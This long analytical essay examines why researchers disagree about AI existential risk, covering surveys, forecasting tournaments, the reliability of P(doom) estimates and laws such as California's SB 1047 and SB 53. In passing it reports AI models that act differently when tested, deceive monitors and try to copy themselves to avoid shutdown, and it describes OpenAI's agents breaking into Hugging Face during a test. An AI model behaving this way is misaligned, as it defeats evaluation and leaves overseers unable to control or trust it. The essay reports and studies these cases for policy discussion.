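People who expect AGI soon have more reason to worry about it, and safety researchers do seem to expect it sooner than their colleagues do. In Field's survey, safety researchers were much more likely to think that existing methods can produce AGI, and much less likely to call it too distant to worry about.

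But among people who are already worried, differences over timing explain little of the disagreement. The summit attendees were asked when there would be an even chance of AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025, and their median answer was 2033. Those who gave earlier dates tended to give a higher probability of catastrophe, but the correlation between date and probability was only −0.25, so timing accounts for about 6% of the variation in those probabilities. Two attendees who both answered 2033 could still have put the probability of catastrophe at 10% and 70%.

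To explain such a gap, we need to know what people think will happen once AGI exists. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with scientists, executives and other public figures. They used three language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into five types: claims about present facts, forecasts, beliefs about what causes what, definitions and values. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk in pairs and identified the conflicting premises.

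LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both think extinction would be terrible, but they disagree about how suddenly AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a mistake. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, which would leave time to develop countermeasures. In his view, if an AI system tries to manipulate someone, that person's own AI assistant will block the attempt, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine. Because the system would keep changing itself, he argues, its makers would need to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of errors for a century or more, and one failure could be final.

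The other pairs show a similar pattern. If arguments conflicted equally often on every type of premise, each type's share of the conflicts would match its share of the premises. The table compares these two shares for basic conflicts, meaning those that don't follow from another conflict.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of basic conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
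| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two sides disagree mostly about mechanisms and predictions, and much less about what AI can do today or what would be good for humanity. Koçak and colleagues call the central question "Design versus Emergence". Some guests see AI as a product whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and control, while others see it as a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what people can foresee. Field independently draws a similar contrast between a tool and an agent. In a months-long structured debate, the disagreement between worried and sceptical forecasters also came mainly from differing forecasts and beliefs about causes.

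One host chose the podcast's guests, many of whom are famous and some of whom are not AI researchers, so they are an unrepresentative sample of the field. Two human reviewers found no invented content in 200 of the extracted arguments. But people often leave their values unstated, so language models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises. The models could have missed a conflict that neither speaker put into words.

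The reaction to Coxon's resignation shows how people can agree on the facts but disagree about what they imply. Security experts quoted in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* thought the incidents on record justified tighter oversight, but not panic. Hubinger also thinks that present models pose little risk, but he is much more alarmed because he expects them to help build something far more dangerous.

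### Money and careers

Each side suspects the other of arguing from self-interest. The Los Angeles Times reports that cynics think large AI companies advertise the danger to attract regulation that will keep out new competitors. People who warn about AI can reply that LeCun and many other sceptics have built their careers on the technology, and that a slowdown would cost them or their employers money. Safety researchers have an interest too, since their jobs depend on people believing that the danger is serious.

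Coxon's case does not fit the simplest version of the cynics' theory well. He left Anthropic two months before his shares were due to vest, because he didn't want to help make the company more valuable if he no longer believed in what it was building. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* adds that he still owns shares in OpenAI, so he did not give up every financial interest in AI. But he has accused OpenAI of irresponsibility and suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models, which seems unlikely to raise the value of those shares.

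Employees in the Palisade interviews said their fears were sincere and not marketing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, but insincere employees would say the same. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind gave a more useful answer when she told viewers to distrust her because the laboratory pays her, as Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports. The Jerusalem Post also says that Anthropic plans to warn investors in its share sale of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This isn't strong evidence of sincerity either, because companies list remote dangers in share-sale documents to protect themselves from lawsuits.

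Surveys give little sign that money is the main cause of the disagreement, because researchers in companies do not differ clearly from those in universities. Field's industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated (3.57 versus 3.27), but there were only 14 of them, so chance could easily produce a gap that size. They were also less inclined to think that safety work wastes time, the opposite of what we would expect if commercial interest shaped their views. In the much larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, about the same share of researchers in universities and companies named existential risk as their main worry.

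These comparisons count against a large effect of working for a company, but they can't rule out subtler effects. A company's safety and product teams have opposite professional interests, so their biases could cancel out in an industry average. Academics may also depend on companies for grants, computing power or future jobs. Koçak and colleagues analysed only the reasons people gave, so they couldn't distinguish a guest who sincerely repeated a convenient belief from one who had reached it by careful thought.

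### Closeness to the technology

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a different explanation after studying the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argued that uncertainty about a technology is lowest among people one step away from producing it. These people use the results or manage the programme, and they tend to take the results as established. The engineers and scientists who produce the technology have more doubts, because they know about the awkward test results and the judgement behind each published figure. Opponents further away are the most doubtful of all. The trough in the title is the middle group's low point on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology.

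Applied to AI, this would mean that the people who train the most advanced models are less sure the models can be controlled than the managers and engineers who build products with them. Coxon's account fits this pattern, since he told Axios that AI models detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and that he saw this daily at work. Somebody who uses a finished model to summarise contracts may never see it. The safety researchers in Field's study, who examine how control could fail, were also the most doubtful that AI could be switched off.

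LeCun's views are hard to reconcile with the theory. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. All three have been about as close to it as anyone, but LeCun doesn't share the other two's fear of it.

Part of the problem is that, with AI, "confidence in the technology" can mean confidence that it will become very powerful or confidence that we can control it. MacKenzie was writing about missiles, and a person who doubted that a missile would hit its target had less confidence in the system in every sense. LeCun doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, and this doubt makes him less afraid, so he can't be sensibly placed on a graph that shows only one kind of certainty.

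Field's survey can't test the theory because it groups people by type of employer, not by how directly they work on the most advanced models. Its industry category could include both someone who trains such models and someone who predicts loan defaults for a bank. A proper test would require asking researchers how directly they work on the most advanced models and, in separate questions, how capable they expect AI to become and how sure they are that people can control it.

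### Cause and effect

The explanations probably reinforce each other. A student who thinks of AI as a tool might dismiss papers about rogue machines as silly without reading them, take a job improving a product, and spend her days with systems that fail in harmless ways. A classmate who thinks of AI as an agent might join a safety fellowship and spend his days trying to make models deceive him. Ten years later, they would differ in their knowledge, expectations, financial interests and closeness to the worrying evidence. Researchers who surveyed them only then would find all these differences correlated with concern, but couldn't tell which came first.

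To find out, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly, starting with doctoral students who haven't yet chosen a speciality. If the students who later go into safety are already more worried in their first year, much of the gap comes from who chooses that work. If they start out no more worried than other students and become worried after studying the subject, Field's explanation looks better. The same survey could compare people's answers before and after they join or leave an AI company. That would test the effect of money more fairly than comparing people who have already chosen different employers.

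## Are such probabilities reliable enough to guide policy?

Researchers' estimates of the risk range from below 1% to 99%, so a government that wanted to act on them would have to choose which to use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, advise governments to use none of them. They argue that the estimates are guesses, and that writing a guess as a percentage makes it look like a measurement. They accept forecasting the risk as an academic exercise, but object to basing policies that restrict people on such forecasts, such as limits on releasing AI models openly. In their view, a democratic government owes an explanation to those who would lose from the limits, and it can't give one if the forecaster can't explain the estimate.

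### Frequencies, theories and guesses

A probability can come from past frequencies. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class takes some judgement (the same city, the same age, the same type of car), but for car accidents the choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. People who estimate the risk from AI have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of the uncertainty is about whether anybody will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it, and that none of these classes can be used to determine that.

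Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied forecasting for decades, argues that events that look unique can usually be grouped with similar events. A Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation or as a country leaving an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this may work for geopolitics, but think extinction by AI is much less like anything that has happened before.

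A probability can also come from a tested theory, as with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and the relation between size and frequency lets them estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters assume that AGI would need about as many computations as a human brain, then make further assumptions about how many that is. Even if these assumptions are right, they don't show whether people could control AGI.

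That leaves subjective probability, the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think this judgement must still be based on frequencies or a theory, and that appealing to it only spares the forecaster from explaining her estimate.

Their division is a little too sharp, because some parts of the risk can be studied. For example, engineers can measure how often a model deceives its monitors. But suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, and good evidence puts the probability of two of them at 50% each, while the third could be anywhere between 0.1% and 50%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a risk of between 0.025% and 12.5%. The evidence on the first two conditions hardly helps, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the third.

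### Checking a forecaster's record

We often trust people who can't explain their judgement if they have usually been right. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Checking this requires many questions at each percentage, and a great many when the probabilities are small.

Suppose Ann and Ben answered the same 1,000 questions about elections, wars and prices, and did equally well on 980 of them. The other 20 were long shots. Ann gave each a 1% chance, Ben gave each a one-in-a-million chance, and none happened. That result was almost certain if Ben was right, but there was still an 82% chance of it (0.99 to the power of 20) if Ann was, so we can't tell from the record whose figure was correct.

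Scoring the forecasts doesn't help much either. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Ann's penalty on each long shot is 0.01², or 0.0001, which adds up to 0.002 for all 20. Ben's total is practically zero. If Ann had said 71% instead of 70% for one ordinary event that did happen, her score would have been 0.0059 lower, which would have put her ahead of Ben.

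Suppose Ann says there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone, and Ben says one in a million. With eight billion people alive, Ann's figure amounts to 80 million expected deaths and Ben's to 8,000. A government has no reason, based on their track records, to prefer either figure.

In a similar thought experiment, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the more accurate one would have the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, each would need about a hundred million. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating remote risks.

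That conclusion is too strong. In their calculation the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance variation between the questions outweighs the difference between the forecasters. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough with the logarithmic score, or about 1,000 if every event had a true chance below 1%. Even fewer would be needed to test Ann's figures. If she gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened, we could be fairly confident that her figures were too high.

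But those 300 events would have to be things like coups, eruptions and bankruptcies. Ann's forecasts of them could show that she handles small probabilities well, but not that she knows anything about superintelligent machines. The lack of a reference class, a set of similar past events, is therefore a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic of small probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and in AI safety circles a high P(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so somebody unsure whether a risk is 0.01% or 1% has reason to lean towards 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the reasons why forecasters might guess too low, arguing that whoever wants to restrict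 freedom has the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for a debate about a ban, but without those reasons the essay can't establish that the estimates are too high on balance.

### The 2022 tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from what they consider the best exercise of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on a particular risk or superforecasters, people whose short-term forecasts had proved unusually accurate. They made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade each other, with bonuses for the most persuasive. Since a correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded, the institute rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

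These were their probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter gave more than | 12% | 1% |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| A quarter gave less than | 0.25% | close to 0% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight. For extinction from any cause, the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports medians of 6% among the experts and 1% among superforecasters. It adds that few people changed their minds.

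Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since no result would prove them wrong for decades. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried the others were. The first pattern could also arise without this bias, because someone who expects AI to be harmless until it becomes far more capable should give ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones.

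The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to readers who quoted the full report in comments on the announcement. One of these readers said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Members of the public had given much lower figures when asked for odds instead of percentages, and another reader asked whether the participants would have done the same. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller among people used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

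Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. The institute analysed 38 of the 172 questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On AI, it looked at the probability each group had given to the actual results.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
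| Score on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the subject experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who insists on using the extinction figures should prefer the superforecasters' estimates. They argue that experts on a subject tend to forecast worse than people trained in forecasting.

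The experts' more accurate forecasts on AI don't mean that we should believe them. Experts also expected faster progress on green technology than superforecasters did, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts may have been closer on AI simply because they are optimistic about how fast their own field will move. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in either group failed to beat an algorithm that assumed nothing would change.

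The most accurate quarter of participants on these questions were also not consistently more or less worried about existential risk than the rest, so the short-range results are no basis for choosing between 3% and 0.38%. This counts equally against sceptics who cite the superforecasters' good record and people who cite the experts.

The tournament's organisers had expected some of these difficulties. Three months before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments were "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk", because feedback is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an essay whose author wanted to rely on such forecasts, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on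 whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range questions.

### Eight weeks of argument

The participants may have disagreed because they had too little time for AI among dozens of other questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, and by the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

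| Median forecast | Sceptical group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (before the debate) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (after the debate) | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

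An existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which either fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year. A permanent dictatorship would not count if it kept most people alive, so these figures aren't comparable with those from AI Impacts. Severe harm was a wider category that included the loss of half the population and very low human wellbeing.

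The two groups agreed that very capable AI was coming this century and almost agreed that it could eventually do terrible damage, but they disagreed about how soon. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. Both are reference classes, so the debate illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint.

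The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to reduce the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Governments that postpone decisions until the forecasters agree would therefore probably still be waiting in 2030.

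Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. This makes it hard to base policy on the estimates, because they already include a guess about policy. If a government relaxed because the estimate had dropped from 25% to 20%, it would remove one of the reasons for the drop. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the same point about asteroids. If everyone is certain that we would deflect a large asteroid, the chance that it kills us is close to zero, but we would still have to deflect it. A single P(doom) doesn't give legislators the two estimates they need, one of the risk with a particular measure in place and one of the risk without it.

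One of the sceptics thought the argument over numbers mattered less than it seemed, because a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die and a 25% chance are both "too damn high" and call for the same response. But the sceptics' median estimate for existential catastrophe was 0.12%, and it is less obvious that a 0.12% risk calls for the same policy as a 20% risk.

### A panel that keeps going

The institute's current project avoids some of these problems by asking mostly about things that people can check within a few years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who give monthly forecasts of what AI will be able to do, who will use it and with what effects. Narayanan is one of the paper's many authors, which is consistent with his essay with Kapoor. The essay recommends forecasting milestones and economic effects because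 forecasters can build up a meaningful record on them. The panel can also show how opinions change. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) returns to a question that the institute first asked in the summer of 2025.

In its ninth round, which the institute presents in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel still estimated the probability of a disaster that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any cause and directly from AI. It also made forecasts about smaller AI disasters and financial losses from cybercrime. The cybercrime forecasts will be easy to score, but if the tournament is any guide, those scores won't help us decide whose catastrophe forecast to believe.

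Such forecasts can be hard even to read correctly. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its first summary of the panel, after readers noticed that it had misreported a question about future scenarios. The answer to that question would be settled by the panel's own judgement, and a forecast that 30% of panellists will describe AI progress as rapid differs from a 30% chance that progress will be rapid.

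### What language models answer

Agreement between forecasters is good evidence only if they reached it independently. In November 2026 Julian Kauk, of the University of Jena, put AI Impacts' general question about extinction or permanent disempowerment to 241 language models from 33 developers, asking each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports a median answer of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of models answering between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among human researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

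Counting the models as 241 more experts would be a mistake. Kauk thinks that they largely repeat what people have written, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, researchers, forecasters or polls. Agreement among them is therefore weak evidence, like agreement among people who all learned about a subject from the same newspaper.

Two results are harder to explain as simple repetition of published estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Models that reasoned for longer gave about the same estimate, but put the upper end of the plausible range higher. Kauk says better models may have more information about their own abilities, but stresses that his data don't show this. They may just recall surveys better, and the survey averages are well above 10%. Developers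 could test this by training a model on text with all published estimates removed. Until someone does, the models' answers are no evidence for or against the researchers' figure.

Human forecasters can converge in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the tournament's published medians to anchor forecasts in future rounds, especially when people earn rewards for predicting each other's answers. The estimates would then converge without anyone having learned anything about the risk.

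### Can governments do without the numbers?

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, answers in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that decision-makers always rely on forecasts, if only implicitly. If a woman refuses to pay $100 to insure a $10,000 painting for a year, she is acting as if the chance of losing it is below about 1%, even if she has never thought of a number. Likewise, a legislature that rejects a precaution against AI because of its cost is treating the risk as too small to justify the expense.

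Leaving out the number is not necessarily neutral, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves find it hard to do without numbers. When Lina Khan called herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a figure of around 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

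But Karger's reply doesn't make any particular estimate more trustworthy. The woman's refusal shows only an upper limit on her estimate, and not even that if she refused because she didn't trust the insurer. Legislators may likewise vote against a licensing scheme because they think it wouldn't work. Making them state a probability would usefully expose their assumptions to criticism, but the figure would still be a guess.

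The other common reply is that governments act on subjective estimates all the time. In 2011, American officials gave Barack Obama estimates of the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan, ranging from about 40% to 95%. The officials could not have calculated these figures from past frequencies, but Obama ordered the raid.

The example shows that a government can reasonably act on a judgement it can't prove, but also why AI is a harder case. The highest estimate in 2011 was a little over twice the lowest, whereas after eight weeks of debate the worried forecasters' median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Intelligence analysts had also made many similar judgements before and learned how they turned out. And the raid did not restrict what Americans could do. Narayanan and Kapoor are most concerned about such restrictions, and hold that the state should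 not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If governments applied that standard strictly, though, they could hardly regulate any new technology.

How reliable an estimate has to be depends on the decision. In a discussion on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, a doctoral researcher argued that P(doom) matters only in relation to specific choices, so the first step is to work out the probability at which each choice would change. Suppose that a duty to report accidents is justified if the risk of extinction by 2100 is above 0.1%. Both medians from the 2022 tournament are higher than that, so for anyone who accepts them as a rough range, the disagreement between experts and superforecasters doesn't affect the decision. If a ban on training larger models is justified only above 2%, only the experts'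 median would support it, and a government can't tell from either group's record which median to use.

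## How has the disagreement shaped actual rules?

Governments have had to decide whether to write rules even though there is no agreed probability of catastrophe. California came closest to voting directly on the question. In August 2024 its legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risk from AI by 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

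### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have regulated how companies build AI models, whatever the models were for. The final text applied to a developer only if training a model took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut down the training and every copy under its control, and write a safety plan. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

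An outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum penalties would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for later ones.

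Many of the best-known supporters of SB 1047 had warned of human extinction, including Hinton, Bengio and the Center for AI Safety, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The bill itself does not use the word "extinction", and the $500 million of damage it refers to would be far less severe.

LeCun, then at Meta, wrote on X that the regulation of AI research rested on an illusion of existential risk spread by a few think tanks. He said the vast majority of researchers thought the idea was nonsense or at least very premature. His claim about researchers was wrong, or at least much too strong. In AI Impacts' survey the previous autumn, more than a third of respondents had given a catastrophe at least a 10% chance.

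Ng's main objection, which didn't depend on the size of the risk, was that legislators should regulate applications and leave the underlying technology alone. He compared the technology to an electric motor, whose maker can't control whether it goes into a blender or a guided bomb. This argument is good for misuse but less convincing for loss of control, because a motor does nothing until somebody installs it, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

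Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in Fortune that the bill would punish developers for what others did with their models, discourage companies from releasing models openly and hamper academic research. She also complained that it did nothing about bias and deepfakes, an objection close to the distraction argument. No university was likely to spend $100 million training a model, so the bill would have affected academics only if companies had stopped releasing models for them to study.

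The bill's most serious practical problem was its effect on open release. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2024) quotes a letter in which Meta told legislators that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". The bill required the original developer to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm even from modified copies, unless someone had retrained the copy with a very large amount of computing power. A company can't cut off the users of a published model, so it would have had to judge in advance what strangers might do with it. The final text limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but the duty of reasonable care still covered modified copies outside it.

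### Who wanted the bill?

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which is evidence against the claim that large companies wanted it as a barrier against smaller rivals. OpenAI said that such risks were a matter for Congress. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk, who owned a competing AI company, also supported the bill. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading laboratories signed a letter supporting it, including some whose employers opposed it.

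The thresholds also suggest that legislators were trying to avoid regulatory capture. An earlier version of SB 1047, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one. Legislators later dropped the second part and added the $100 million minimum training cost, partly to reassure start-ups. Supporters could then say on their website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that the vast majority of start-ups would have few or no new duties.

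There is also little sign that SB 1047 distracted California's legislators from other AI risks. In Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, the governor counted more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. The same legislature passed those bills and SB 1047, though it might have passed more such bills without SB 1047.

### The veto

Newsom gave three main reasons. He thought a law aimed only at the largest models might give the public false confidence, because smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill ignored whether anyone used a system for critical decisions or in high-risk settings, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. And he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities are developing.

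The first reason would justify a broader law and the second a narrower one. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained in a statement from his office that the governor had criticised it both for not going far enough and for going too far. Someone who wants to regulate dangerous uses of models of any size could consistently hold both views, but that would be a different kind of law, and it wouldn't apply until somebody used the model.

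Newsom was right about a weakness in the thresholds. A state agency could have updated the threshold for computing operations every year from 2027, but the $100 million minimum was fixed, apart from inflation. Suppose a training run costs $120 million, and the price of computing then halves. A second company could repeat the run for $60 million and have no duties, although its model would be just as dangerous. Legislators had created this problem by protecting small firms, and the provision they removed would have solved much of it.

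The argument that regulation was premature played a smaller role in the veto than the critics' campaign might suggest. Newsom called AI "a technology still in its infancy", and the state's main business lobby used the same word about efforts to regulate it (CalChamber, 2024). But he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and asked for better evidence and a different design.

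We don't know how much the lobbying mattered. The veto message contains arguments that opponents had made, including Ng's preference for regulating how AI is used, and Newsom mentioned that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He may have found the arguments convincing, feared losing the companies, or both.

### Narrower state laws

When he vetoed the bill, the governor recruited experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Li was one of them. Their group reported in June 2025 and recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that somebody collect reports of incidents and that the law protect whistleblowers. Wiener put these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. One of the best-known opponents of SB 1047 therefore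 contributed ideas to a law about much the same dangers, which suggests that she objected mostly to the earlier bill's method.

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The legislature had passed a stronger version that prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Anthropic, but not OpenAI, had endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. Both companies welcomed the New York law while asking for a federal one.

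The Californian approach has since spread to a Utah bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026), and to the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

| Bill | Developers covered | Main duties | Outcome |
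|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million per model | Ability to shut down, safety plan, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for firms above $500 million in revenue | Published safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Law |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Much as in SB 53 | Published safety plan, incident reports | Law |
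| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties from $500 million in revenue | Published safety plan, child protection plan, incident reports, whistleblowers' right to sue | Died in the state Senate |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (2026) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Incident reports, audits, emergency orders to suspend development | Not passed by early December 2026 |

SB 53's revenue test exempts small firms from most of the burden. The law caps fines at $1 million per violation, compared with at least $10 million under SB 1047 for a first violation that caused harm. It also has no compulsory audit and no ban on releasing dangerous models. SB 53 consists mainly of a duty to have a safety policy, tell the state about it and follow it, which is how the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047, summed up most of that earlier bill in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*.

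SB 53, the narrower law, might not have required a report of the most important incident so far, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody, and deception by a model only if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the break-in, so a lawyer could argue that OpenAI had nothing to report. SB 1047's definition of an "incident" included any unrequested autonomous behaviour that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, a much easier test to meet. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, published by CNA, that AI companies disclosed several later breakouts only weeks or months after they happened. A 72-hour rule would have forced earlier disclosure of at least the most serious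 ones.

The Utah bill is a good test of the distraction argument because it addressed two kinds of risk. It would have required large developers to publish a public safety plan, and those with popular chatbots to publish a child protection plan as well. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill". The bill then failed, so a measure against a present harm was lost along with the public safety requirement. But the immediate obstacle was the administration's opposition, and concern about catastrophe had not kept Fiefia from considering children's safety.

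### The EU AI Act

The AI Act also covers both kinds of risk. It bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Separate rules apply to developers of general-purpose models, with further duties if a model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Developers of such models must test them, including by simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

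European legislators evidently didn't think they had to choose between the two sides' concerns. The examples of systemic risk in the Act's introductory part include models that copy themselves or escape human control, as well as discrimination, disinformation and damage to privacy.

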